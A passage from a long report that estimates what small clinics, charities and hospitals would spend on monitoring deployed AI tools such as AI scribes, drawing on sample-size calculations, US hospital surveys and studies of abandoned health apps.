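An organisation's size has little effect on v but a large effect on F ÷ N. If we ignore v and assume the whole CAD 188,338 in the Canadian estimate is fixed, a hospital network with 50,000 cases a year would pay CAD 3.77 per case. A hospital with 2,000 cases a year would pay CAD 94 per case, more than the CAD 54.65 the model saves per patient.

This overstates the small hospital's disadvantage, since it could rent less computing power and hire an engineer part-time. An engineer for four hours a week would cost about CAD 9,200 a year at the same wage, or CAD 4.59 per case. But someone who works four hours a week has to understand the same system, read the same update notices and investigate the same strange results as someone who works 40. I know of no measurement that shows how far F can fall before the monitoring stops being any good.

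Large organisations also spread their fixed costs over many systems. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*, one team at Mayo helps decide when a model is ready for use, who will own it and how its performance will be monitored. The cost of that team is divided among many models, so the share per model is small. A clinic whose only AI system is a scribe has to assign all its fixed monitoring costs to that one system.

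With a subscription product, the vendor pays for the engineers and hosting and recovers the money from all its customers. The clinic's own F then covers only the work the vendor doesn't do. For an AI scribe, that includes checking whether the notes are accurate for the clinic's patients.

### How many cases someone has to read

For statistical reasons, a clinic with a hundredth as many patients as another needs more than a hundredth as much checking.

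Suppose that 5% of a scribe's notes have contained an error worth correcting, and the clinic wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. Someone reads a random sample of notes and counts the errors. The clinic accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test), and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of notes is

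n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old error rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.645 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10, the top line is (0.359 + 0.252)², or about 0.373, and the bottom line is 0.0025. The answer is about 150 notes. At 10 minutes each, they take 25 hours to read. The clinic would expect seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 12 or 13.

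The formula does not include the number of patients the clinic treats. The same was true at Stanford, where Lu and colleagues needed 176 labelled patients in primary care and only 66 in hospital medicine. They needed more in primary care because they expected 20% of those patients to be at high risk, compared with 40% in hospital medicine.

What does change the answer is the size of the deterioration that the clinic wants to catch:

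| Error rate rises from 5% to | Notes to read | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | About 820 | 137 hours |
| 10% | About 150 | 25 hours |
| 20% | About 21 | 3.5 hours |

A small clinic can therefore afford to check for severe failures. The collapse in coding accuracy at UW Health was large enough to detect with 20 notes. Moderate declines cost more to detect. The figure of 150 notes also applies only if the clinic already knows its old error rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 340 notes from before the suspected change and another 340 from after.

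The total assumes that each note takes 10 minutes to review, and it changes in proportion to that figure. If each label took one minute, as the judgements at Stanford did, 150 cases would take two and a half hours. A reviewer who has to listen to a 15-minute consultation will need longer than 10 minutes.

Rare but serious errors, such as a missing allergy, take far more reading. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the clinic needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

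(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in no more than one in 1,000 notes, a clinic would have to read about 3,000 notes and find none, which would take 500 hours. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If the clinic found one serious error, it would have to read about 4,700 notes in total, with no others, to reach the same conclusion.

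Now compare a small clinic where the scribe writes 40 notes a week with a hospital where it writes 4,000. Both check 150 notes every quarter, which takes 100 hours a year:

| | Clinic, 40 notes a week | Hospital, 4,000 notes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in a year | 2,080 | 208,000 |
| Share of notes that someone checks | 29% | 0.3% |
| Checking time, spread over all notes | 2.9 minutes a note | 1.7 seconds a note |
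| Time to produce 150 notes | Almost 4 weeks | Less than a day |
| Time to produce 3,000 notes | 75 weeks | Less than a week |

If the scribe saved a minute per note, about what the Taiwanese tool saved per handover document, the clinic would spend nearly three times as long on checks as it saved. At the hospital, the checks would take only a small fraction of the time saved.

The clinic can't shorten the 75 weeks by spending more money. The vendor will probably update the scribe several times in that period, so the 3,000 notes won't all come from the same version. The clinic therefore can't show from its own notes that the current version makes serious errors less than once in 1,000 cases. The hospital has enough notes within days, though it may still be unwilling to pay for 500 hours of reading.

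Monitoring is harder for specific groups of patients. A clinic that wants to know whether the scribe has become worse for patients with limited English needs 150 notes from those patients alone. Even at Stanford, the primary care audit of 338 patients included only nine Hispanic men with their race recorded as "Other", and the doctors judged only one of them to be at high risk. That was too few for Lu and colleagues to draw a conclusion about the group.

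Sample size matters even to a clinic that reads all its notes. Reading them shows exactly how many errors last week's notes contained, but the clinic also wants to know whether the scribe will go on making more errors, and 40 notes are weak evidence of that.

The other objection is that doctors are already supposed to read every note, so recording each error they correct would give the clinic its labels at almost no extra cost. This is probably the cheapest monitoring available to a small clinic, but a falling error count could also mean that doctors had begun to sign drafts without reading them.

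It may also be sensible for a small clinic to check less. When the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the clinic gets two more faulty notes a week and the hospital gets 200 more. An hour of checking therefore protects about a hundred times as many patients at the hospital, and the clinic might do more good by spending that hour phoning someone about a test result. But 100 such clinics together have as many patients as the hospital, and if each clinic decides not to check, nobody is protecting those patients unless the clinics pool their cases.

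### Getting more from each label

Better statistical methods can reduce the amount of reading that monitoring requires. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates and are "label-efficient", meaning they use as few labels as possible. Their proposal covers predictive models but not language models, partly because they consider monitoring unsolved even for the simpler predictive models.

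The procedure begins with a comparison that needs no labels. For a model that predicts missed appointments, an analyst would compare this quarter's patients with those from before the model went into use, looking at things like age, distance from the clinic and how far ahead people book. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst moves on to the model's accuracy. This second test raises the alarm only if

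accuracy before − accuracy now > τ,

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the largest fall that the clinic has decided it can tolerate. If the model fails, the analyst looks for the patients most affected and collects further labels from them.

The clinic saves money by not paying for labels while its patients stay the same. But a model can get worse without any change in the patients' recorded details. For example, the clinic might start sending text reminders, so that people who used to miss appointments now turn up. Dolin and colleagues call this concept drift, and their test for it needs labels. Comparing patients would also miss a silent update, which changes the system but not the patients. The clinic might notice a sudden change in the scores, as an analyst could have done when the number of flags fell at the University of Pennsylvania, but it couldn't tell from that change alone whether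 the scores had become better or worse.

For this reason Dolin and colleagues accept that testing performance requires correct answers from after deployment. They suggest ways to need fewer, such as examining the results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. Abraham Wald devised a standard method for this in the 1940s. Using it to check the scribe, with the same error rates as before, the clinic could stop after 29 error-free notes, or raise the alarm if it found six errors in the first 30. On average it would read roughly 80 to 95 notes instead of 150, saving about 10 hours. Some checks would run longer than 150 notes, and the clinic can't know in advance which.

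Another way is active labelling, in which people label the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where the model was unsure. The model usually makes more errors on these cases than on ordinary ones, so the analyst has to correct for that before estimating the overall error rate. A clinic can also use a cheaper substitute for the correct answer, like Stanford's question about surprise, though it will sometimes be wrong.

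Most of these methods save reading time but need more expert time, so they lower v and raise F, which is awkward for a small organisation. Wald's method is an exception, because once somebody has worked out the stopping points, a practice manager can follow them from a printed chart.

### Having AI review the AI

The most serious challenge to these estimates is that a language model could do the reading. In the article that Scientific American carried, experts raised the idea of AI monitoring AI, with a human data specialist monitoring both, but they all said this would require even more money. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked, "How many more people are we going to need?" The interviews took place no later than around the start of 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

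Having a model review the notes looks very cheap. If each review cost two cents, as a handover draft did in Taiwan, 150 notes would cost US$3, and the clinic could have all 2,080 of its notes reviewed for about US$42 a year. Checking for rare errors, which would otherwise take 500 hours of reading, would cost US$60.

The reviewer makes mistakes of its own, however, and they affect what the clinic can conclude. The share of notes it flags is

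flagged share = (error rate × share of errors it catches) + (share of clean notes × false-alarm rate).

Suppose the language-model reviewer catches two thirds of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. (UW Health's language-model reviewer found about two thirds of the codes that human coders found, and a current model may do better.) It then flags 8.1% of all notes when 5% contain an error, and 11.2% when 10% do. This makes the doubling in errors harder to detect, so the same test needs about 540 notes instead of 150. Reviewing them at two cents each costs only US$11. The hospital produces 540 notes in less than a day, so the larger sample hardly affects it, but the clinic needs more than 13 weeks to produce that many.

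A change in the reviewer can also look like a change in the scribe. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 8%, perhaps because the vendor had updated the model, the flagged share would rise to 10.9% even though the scribe was no less accurate. Someone who saw only the flagged share could hardly tell this from a doubling of the scribe's errors, so a person has to read some notes to find out which has happened.

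At the old error rate, the reviewer would flag about 44 of 540 notes, and a clinician could read those in a little over seven hours. That would show how many of the flags are false alarms, but not how many errors the reviewer missed. To estimate the missed errors, the clinician also has to read a random sample of the notes the reviewer passed. If a sample of about 60 contained no errors, the rule of three would put the share of passed notes that are faulty at no more than 5%. Reading that sample takes another 10 hours, which brings the total to about 17, only moderately less than the 25 hours for the purely human check.

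Later checks could be much cheaper, since rerunning the reviewer on a fixed set of labelled notes costs very little. Someone could also plant known errors in a few dozen notes and count how many the reviewer finds. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test would tend to overstate how many errors the reviewer catches, but it takes an afternoon regardless of how many patients the clinic has.

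AI review weakens the claim that monitoring is too expensive for small organisations, because it removes most of the routine reading, which is the largest cost in the quarterly check. The organisation still has to pay for choosing the reviewer, testing it against human labels and investigating what it flags, and the first two are fixed costs. A vendor could test a reviewer once for all its customers, but they would then be trusting the vendor to assess its own work.

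AI review helps the clinic least with rare, serious errors. A reviewer that catches only two thirds of them would have to check about 4,500 notes and find none to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. The clinic could easily afford the US$90 for that review, but it would need more than two years to write that many notes.

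## How do clinics, nonprofits and small firms monitor their AI today?

The best evidence comes from US hospitals, though even the small ones are bigger than a three-doctor clinic. The American Hospital Association surveys all of them every year about their information technology. It sends the survey to each chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer, fill it in. In 2024 the association asked for the first time whether hospitals check predictive AI after putting it into use.

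*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, written for the US government by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that about 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records. Of those hospitals, 79% monitored at least some of their models, and 58% monitored all or most.

### One survey, several figures

People who cite the survey tend to give only one of the two figures. The news site Healthcare Dive reported that 79% of hospitals evaluated or monitored their predictive AI after putting it into use. Conteh and colleagues write that "only 58.1%" of hospitals did so in 2024, but that is almost certainly the share that monitored all or most of their models. Someone who read both would think two surveys disagreed. The figures are easy to confuse because the federal brief gives the 79% in its text and the 58%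 only in a chart.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives a third figure from the same survey, with 53.3% of hospitals monitoring all or most of their models. It also counts hospitals whose models run only outside the record system, about a tenth of hospitals with predictive AI. Including such a small group would lower the average by nearly five points only if very few of those hospitals monitored most of their models, unless the two analyses treated blank answers differently. This possible gap in monitoring matters for small organisations that rent their AI as a separate subscription.

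In the survey, 79% of hospitals reported monitoring their AI and 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% for "none" if, as seems likely, the brief counts the "don't know" answers in its total. At some of the "don't know" hospitals, a department head may have checked a model without telling the chief information officer, so the true share that monitored something could be anywhere from 79% to 97%. Still, if the chief information officer can't say whether anyone checks the hospital's AI, it seems unlikely that anyone there is coordinating the work.

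Only 51% of hospitals replied to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched US hospitals in characteristics such as size, ownership and region. If hospitals that neglect their AI were also less likely to reply, the weighting doesn't correct for that, and the true rates are lower.

The survey also grouped one-time checks with ongoing monitoring. It asked what share of models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" with the hospital's own data. A hospital that checked each model once, a month after launch, could truthfully answer "all models", and so could UW Health, where people reviewed the AI scribe's figures every week.

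### Independent and remote hospitals

Independent hospitals monitor much less than hospitals in a larger system. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models, against 62% of system members. The rate was 47% for critical access hospitals (small, remote hospitals, generally with no more than 25 beds) and 61% for other hospitals. The brief doesn't say that this breakdown refers to all or most models, but it must, because the average of 38% and 62%, weighted by the number of hospitals of each kind that use predictive AI, is 58%.

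The figure for independent hospitals is probably based on fewer than 200 hospitals, so it could be off by several points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

The rate also varied by ownership. It was 81% at for-profit hospitals, 56% at nonprofit hospitals and 48% at hospitals owned by state or local government. One possible reason is that a commercial chain can set a single policy for all its hospitals, in which case the 81% reflects the decisions of a few head offices.

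The gap also seems to be growing, at least for local validation, which means testing a model on the deployer's own data and cases. The share of hospitals in health systems that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy this way rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024. Among independent hospitals, the share went from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be noise.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of money. Independent hospitals are also more likely to be small and to use one of the less common record systems, and they are less likely to build their own models (23% of those with predictive AI did, against 55% of system members). Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues came closer in a *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested most or all of their models locally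 for accuracy and 44% for bias (working less well for some groups of patients). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins, in members of hospital systems, and in hospitals that had developed their own models.

The result for margins supports the claim that small organisations don't check their AI because they can't afford to, but the result for hospitals that build their own models suggests that skills matter too. Nong and colleagues, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, explain the second result by "the similarities in technical expertise" that building and testing require. Skilled staff cost money, but a grant for monitoring would do little for a hospital that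 has nobody with the skills to do it. In McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong adds that poorer hospitals tend to buy models "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for quite different patients. These hospitals arguably need local testing more than the hospitals that already do it.

Nong's team also suggested that a hospital might skip thorough testing because it lacks the money or technical capacity, underestimates the possible harm, sees no financial reward, or believes that nobody requires the testing. Only some of these reasons are financial, and the survey can't separate them. In its 2026 questionnaire, the association asks hospitals without an electronic record system whether the obstacle was the purchase price or the "ongoing cost of maintaining and upgrading systems", but it asks no such question about AI.

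### Scribes and other generative tools

These monitoring figures cover predictive models, but the AI that a small clinic is most likely to buy today is a scribe. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, and found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 73% used an AI scribe. The 2024 figure was 32%, but it covered only tools built into the record system. On that narrower measure, the share still nearly doubled in a year, to 61%.

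Richwine and colleagues do not report on monitoring. The American Hospital Association (2026) sent out a questionnaire this year with separate questions on monitoring predictive and generative AI, so the results should show how many hospitals check their AI scribes. It also has a question on whether hospitals use AI agents, but no separate question on whether they monitor them.

The closest evidence on generative AI so far is indirect. Everson and colleagues examined whether the hospitals that adopted it early were already testing and monitoring their predictive models well. They counted how many of three practices (testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after deployment) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. Nearly a third of hospitals applied none of the practices that widely, and just under half applied all three.

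| Practices applied to most or all predictive models | Share already using generative AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 55% |
| All three | 40% |

The hospitals that checked AI most thoroughly were not the quickest to adopt it. Everson and colleagues suggest that some of them were waiting for better evidence. A hospital's supplier seems to have mattered more to adoption than the hospital's ability to check the product. Among hospitals that used Epic's record system, 49% already had generative AI built into it, compared with 16% of those that used Oracle's. When a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a hospital already rents, the hospital can start using the feature without deciding who will check it.

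Commercial surveys suggest that management has lagged behind as well. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2025 survey of 233 US health systems, of which 88% used AI and 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. An organisation could fall short of that demanding standard and still check its AI scribe every week.

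### Clinics, charities and small firms

Doctors outside hospitals also use these tools. In a 2024 survey cited by Everson and colleagues, 31% of family physicians used AI for clerical work such as drafting messages and notes. It is much less clear how many of them check it systematically. The hospital rates probably overstate how many small practices monitor their AI, since even a remote hospital usually has someone who can answer a survey about information technology. But a family doctor who corrects each note before signing it is checking the AI scribe in a way that the hospital survey would not count.

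America's community health centres, nonprofit clinics that mostly treat people on low incomes, are a better example of an under-resourced organisation. The *2024 Health IT & Health Data Needs Assessment* (2025), from their national association, NACHC, covers both the use and the evaluation of AI tools. Training slides from CHCANYS, the New York association, list the centres' uses of AI, including documentation, grant reports, compliance tracking, identifying patients at risk and deciding whom to contact first. A model that wrongly ranks a patient low on a call list could delay that patient's care.

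Some centres have begun by setting rules for AI use. In the Indian Health Service's 2026 slides, *Operationalizing AI in Community Health Centers*, the first step was a formal AI policy that separated approved products from consumer ones. Such a policy is inexpensive and sensible, and it keeps patient details out of public chatbots, but it won't detect when an approved product has become less accurate.

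None of these surveys covers small firms or charities outside health care, and the hospital data don't allow even a rough estimate for them. A food bank has no chief information officer, no inspector who asks about its software, and usually no measured outcome to compare with the AI's output. Surveys of how many firms use AI can't fill the gap unless they also cover monitoring after adoption. Researchers could adapt the hospital question quite easily by asking firms what share of their AI tools anyone had checked in the past three months, who checked them, and whether that person had paid time for it. Without such data, no one can reliably say what percentage of charities or small firms monitor their AI.

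### Money that pays for the start

An organisation that wants to monitor its AI may have funding to adopt the technology but not to keep monitoring it. In 2025, for example, the US Congress created a $50 billion rural health fund, which hospitals can use for training and technical help in adopting new technology, including AI. In Healthcare Brew's *Rural healthcare crosses fingers for AI investment, reimbursement*, Carrie Cochran-McClain of the National Rural Health Association welcomed the fund as a way to start up these tools, but said "there needs to be a sustainable path to support them" outside it. She also said that about half of rural hospitals have negative operating margins, so many would struggle to take over the cost.

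Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has a similar gap. It makes extra payments for some newly approved technology, including some AI devices. According to Healthcare Brew, a device usually qualifies only for the first few years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The payment may then shrink or disappear, though the hospital still has to check the device for drift. An AI scribe that isn't a medical device doesn't qualify for these payments.

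Charities face a similar problem with project grants. Suppose a foundation gives an advice charity £40,000 to set up a chatbot over one year, and lets it spend 10% on overheads. That £4,000 has to cover the project's share of rent, accounts, insurance and management. The project budget can pay for the chatbot's first tests. In the second year, the chatbot is still running but the grant has ended, so the two hours of checking it needs each month become an overhead. The charity could apply for another grant, but it may find it easier to raise money for a new service than for reading the old one's transcripts. This argument is based on how project grants commonly work, and how often this happens with AI is an open question. A funder could solve the problem fairly cheaply by letting the charity set aside part of the first grant for later checks.

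Uncertain income makes upkeep harder to fund, even when the rules allow spending on it. KFF's *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services* notes that Congress has funded the US government only through December 11, 2026, and that community health centres expect more uninsured patients. A manager who doesn't know next month's income can still sign up for an AI scribe that can be cancelled at short notice, but hiring someone to check it is a longer commitment.

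### Work that belongs to nobody

Some organisations can afford to monitor their AI but don't. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) is based on interviews with 21 people who work on medical AI, mainly clinical informaticists (specialists in health data and software), with some lawyers and ethicists, computer scientists and clinicians. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse in use, but the study found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintenance, even at large academic hospitals that build their own AI. One senior informaticist recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier, then settled on a yearly check because it was better than nothing.

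When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor the AI, people tended to name somebody else. A machine learning researcher thought making sure deployment goes well wasn't a researcher's job, and doubted that the hospital's IT team could do it either. Another computer scientist said that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". Doctors are the usual fallback because they see the output, but a legal expert compared relying on them to taking the whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which many professions are involved with the AI but none takes responsibility for maintaining it.

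One interviewee said that the laboratory computer system at a medical institution where they had worked produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher found that the data made no sense. This was ordinary software, and the hospital presumably had an IT budget, but it still needed someone assigned to check the results.

The survey seems to contradict this, because only 3% of hospitals said that nobody was accountable for evaluating their models. But 74% named more than one party, and a quarter named four. If each party assumes that another is doing the checks, it's possible that nobody is doing them. A chief information officer may also be reluctant to tell a national survey that nobody is in charge, while people who agree to an interview about AI maintenance may be unusually worried about it.

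Owens and colleagues also recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all of them do some academic research, so the study offers little direct evidence about small clinics. It does weaken the idea that lack of money explains everything, since the interviewees work at some of the best-funded organisations in medicine. Owens and colleagues emphasise incentives more: hospitals want to avoid being "left behind", and an institution that never looks for failures may escape liability for them. The interviews support the first motive well, but the argument for the second relies heavily on earlier sociological work about deliberate ignorance.

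Where people do monitor AI, the work often depends on goodwill. *The Wild West of Medicine*, a study based on 22 interviews with radiology practitioners in the US and UK, found that clinicians often oversee AI voluntarily. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, most participants wanted the hospital and the vendor to share responsibility, and two thought the vendor should compensate the hospital for its feedback. Voluntary monitoring ends when the volunteer leaves, and paid staff move on too. An informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues described being able to afford only junior engineers, training them until they understood the models, and then losing them to better-paid jobs.

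Small organisations can more easily identify who is responsible for monitoring their AI. In a clinic with three doctors and a manager, anyone can find out in a minute who checks the AI scribe, provided someone has been given the job. But a small organisation is also more vulnerable if that person leaves, because nobody else is likely to know how the checks work.

Naming an owner isn't enough, though. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when people could interpret the results and there was a way to correct problems. The survey doesn't measure either, so a hospital that reviews a model weekly and can switch it off gives the same answer as one that receives a quarterly report nobody reads.

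### Whether small organisations need less monitoring

The low monitoring rates would matter less if small organisations used little AI and used it for harmless things. The first condition is partly true. In the survey, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, and 38% of those reported monitoring most of it. About 23% of all independent hospitals (37% × 62%) therefore used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it.

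| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 | Of those, monitored all or most models | Share of all hospitals that used it without reporting this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% | 23% |
| Member of a system | 86% | 62% | 33% |
| Critical access | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 61% | 31% |

The last column includes hospitals that monitored only some of their models and those that didn't know. Even so, it shows the reverse of the usual pattern. System hospitals were more likely than independent ones to be running predictive AI with incomplete monitoring, because a much larger share of them used it.

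This protection lasts only while independent hospitals use predictive AI less than system members do. If they adopted it at the system members' rate of 86% and monitored it no better than before, their 23% would rise to 53%. Some differences in use are already smaller for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but found no significant difference for generative AI. Independent hospitals were still less likely to use either kind.

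Survey estimates of how much AI small hospitals use also differ. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 survey by Black Book Research in which 8% of rural community and critical access hospitals used "AI-driven analytics for predictive healthcare". In the hospital association's survey the year before, the figure for critical access hospitals was 50%. That survey's question also covered older statistical risk scores, which probably explains some of the difference. A hospital manager may not think of a 20-year-old risk score as AI, and so may not think to monitor it.

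Nong told Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that under-resourced hospitals have "two bad choices". They can use AI tools they can't validate, or go without and perhaps miss something that would have helped their patients.

The second point, that small organisations use AI for less dangerous things, is harder to judge because administrative tools can do more damage than they appear to. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were less likely to test models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. Nong doesn't think the survey reveals major clinical dangers, since hospitals already have lawyers and quality teams who watch clinical care. Nong worries more that a model might cut patients' appointments short or send their bills to a debt collector sooner, and that nobody is watching for either.

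The University of California, San Francisco health system found such a problem in a scheduling tool. The tool predicted which patients would miss their appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. If both patients turned up, each had less time with the clinician. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the health system decided against double-booking and instead offered the patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, telehealth visits, and help with transport or childcare. A small clinic could spot this kind of problem without labelling any cases if its vendor told it what information the model uses and what the software does with the prediction.

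## What do studies of abandoned digital health apps show?

An organisation that can't keep up the checks on an AI system may eventually switch it off, or the vendor may drop the product first. Few studies look at how often either happens with AI, but researchers have studied similar events in digital health apps for more than a decade. They call these events "abandonment", but they also use the word when a patient loses interest in an app, which is much more common and very different from a clinic's supplier closing down.

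### Users who stop opening an app

*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression and emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installs, using a year of data from a commercial panel of phone users. For the median app, 3.3% of the people who had installed it and opened it at least once used it on day 30, a figure researchers still quote.

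The day-30 retention rate appears to count only people who opened an app on that day, but people tend to read it as the share who were still using the app a month later. *Persuasive Systems Design Features of Smartphone Apps for Psychosis*, for example, reports that only 3.3% of users were "still accessing the app after 30 days". If everyone who kept an app used it once a week, about a seventh of them would open it on any given day, so 3.3% on day 30 would mean that about 23% were still using it. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?*, which used different data, found that 37% of users in 2019 and 31% in 2020 were using their apps 21 days after they started.

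Reviews that combine many studies also have to combine different definitions of abandonment. In *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps*, Kidman, Curtis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 studies with 525,824 participants and estimate that a median of about 70% of users stopped within 100 days. One of these studies counted an app as abandoned after seven days without use, and another after four weeks. Half the users had stopped within days in two studies, but only after about 240 days in another.

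*Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* (Meyerowitz-Katz, Ravi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 17 studies of apps that help people manage chronic diseases and found an average dropout rate of 43%. The individual rates ranged from 9% to more than 80%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular app. The trial with the lowest rate counted patients as users if they sent at least one report through the app during the year.

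People also use apps more when they are in a trial. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (Smith, Ward and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which trial participants used mental health programmes about four times as much as people outside trials. Trials probably overstate chatbot use too. In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 41 trials, about 18% of participants dropped out of short studies and 27% out of long ones.

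Retention looks much lower in a study of people who found a chatbot through online advertisements. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed 348 active users of Clare, a mental health chatbot built on a large language model. Of these, 53 (15.2%) met the criteria for continued use at four weeks and 21 (6.0%) at eight weeks. Users also had to fill in questionnaires to meet the criteria, so some of the others may have stopped filling them in but kept talking to Clare.

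These figures matter to anyone who hopes to treat depression with an app, but they are very little help in judging safety. Someone who stops using a chatbot is no longer exposed to its mistakes, and Smith and colleagues point out that some people leave because they have recovered or met their goal. The figures are also a poor guide to how long staff will use an AI system at work, because staff often can't choose to stop using it, as with a receptionist who needs the clinic's scheduling software.

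User dropout can mislead the people who monitor a system. After four weeks, the Clare users who remained reported a clear rise in life satisfaction. Schäfer and colleagues warn that this can't be attributed to Clare, since the study had no control group and the people who left were not a random sample. A charity that surveyed the regular users of its advice chatbot would have the same problem, because the survey would miss people who left after getting a useless answer in the first week. The charity would learn more by contacting some of the people who had used the chatbot once and never returned.

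### Developers who stop selling or updating an app

*Quantifying App Store Dynamics* (Larsen, Nicholas and Christensen, 2016) measured how quickly depression apps disappear, using a script that searched the Australian Android and Apple stores every day from January to September 2015. When an app dropped out of the search results, the script searched for it directly to check whether it had become less popular or was no longer in the store. Half of the Android search results changed within 130 days, but about three quarters of the Android apps were still available to download when the study ended.

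Larsen and colleagues tracked 347 clinically relevant depression apps and report that about a quarter became unavailable during the study, or one every 2.9 days. That rate sounds alarming partly because they tracked so many apps. On Android, 34% of the relevant apps disappeared, compared with 16% of the irrelevant ones.

Studies of other health apps have found comparable losses. The reviewers in *Stress Management Apps* went back to 121 apps after two years and found that 46 had left both stores. In *Smartphone Apps for Smoking Cessation*, a database of 228 apps lost 71 between July 2021 and November 2022 because they no longer worked. Färnqvist, Thiele and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Mobile Apps for Cancer Recovery*, searched in December 2024 for 151 apps that another team had identified in 2018, and found 45. These periods have different lengths, but each loss can be converted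 into a yearly rate:

yearly loss = 1 − (share remaining)^(1 ÷ years).

| Type of app | Time between counts | Share lost | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | About 8 months | 25% | About 35% |
| Smoking cessation | 16 months | 31% | About 24% |
| Stress management | 2 years | 38% | About 21% |
| Cancer recovery | About 6 years | 70% | About 18% |

The longer studies may find lower rates because the weakest apps disappear first, though the apps in each study also differ in other ways. At 20% a year, about two thirds of the products on sale today would be gone in five years.

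I don't expect AI scribes to disappear at this rate, because many health apps are free and earn their developers little, while scribe vendors charge every clinic a subscription. But some of the risk carries over. Wang and Wang cite an evaluation of AI scribes in England that describes the vendor market as immature and volatile.

The reason an app disappeared is often unclear. Larsen and colleagues mention that the developer may have withdrawn it or let a store account lapse, or the store may have removed it. Färnqvist and colleagues suspect a lack of money and the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021 and required costly validation for some apps that give self-care advice. But they compared only two dates, so they can't say how many of the apps had disappeared before the regulation applied. Some of the apps that disappeared because of the regulation may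 have been no loss, since hardly any of the cancer apps had good evidence to support them.

Good trial results don't seem to keep an app available. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* identified 81 self-guided apps that researchers had tested in controlled trials, but the public could get only 42 of them. The unavailable apps had done slightly better in their trials (an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, against 0.33 for the available ones), although the difference could easily be due to chance. A clinic can therefore learn something from published results about how well an AI tool works, but probably not much about how long the vendor will support it.

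The consequences can be serious when patients can't switch to another product. The American company Second Sight made a retinal implant, the Argus II, that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. It stopped making the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people had received its implants, and in 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that they could no longer count on the company for repairs or replacement parts. If an implant failed, its owner lost that vision and still had the hardware in their eye.

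A clinic whose scribe vendor closes is in a much better position, because the doctors can go back to typing while they look for another product. It may still lose stored drafts, templates and logs, and it will have to retrain everyone, so contract terms for vendor exit matter. The worst-placed organisations are those that have given up their old way of working, such as a charity that let its phone volunteers go when it introduced an advice chatbot.

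A product can also survive a change of developer. Clare came from the Berlin-linked start-up clare&me and now belongs to HealthyCloud. A new owner might spend more or less on the product, and users would have trouble telling which.

### Organisations that stop running a service

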